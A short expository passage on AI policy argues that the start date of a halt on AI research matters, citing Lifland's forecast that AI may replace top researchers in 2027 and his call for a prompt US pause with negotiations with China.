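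The date a halt starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. Lifland and colleagues expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. A halt that began before then would mainly have to restrain a few thousand people and their large data centres. If governments took two years to negotiate one, copies of such an AI might already exist when it began, and a defector with a stolen copy could continue the research without hiring anybody. This is one reason Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China during the pause.
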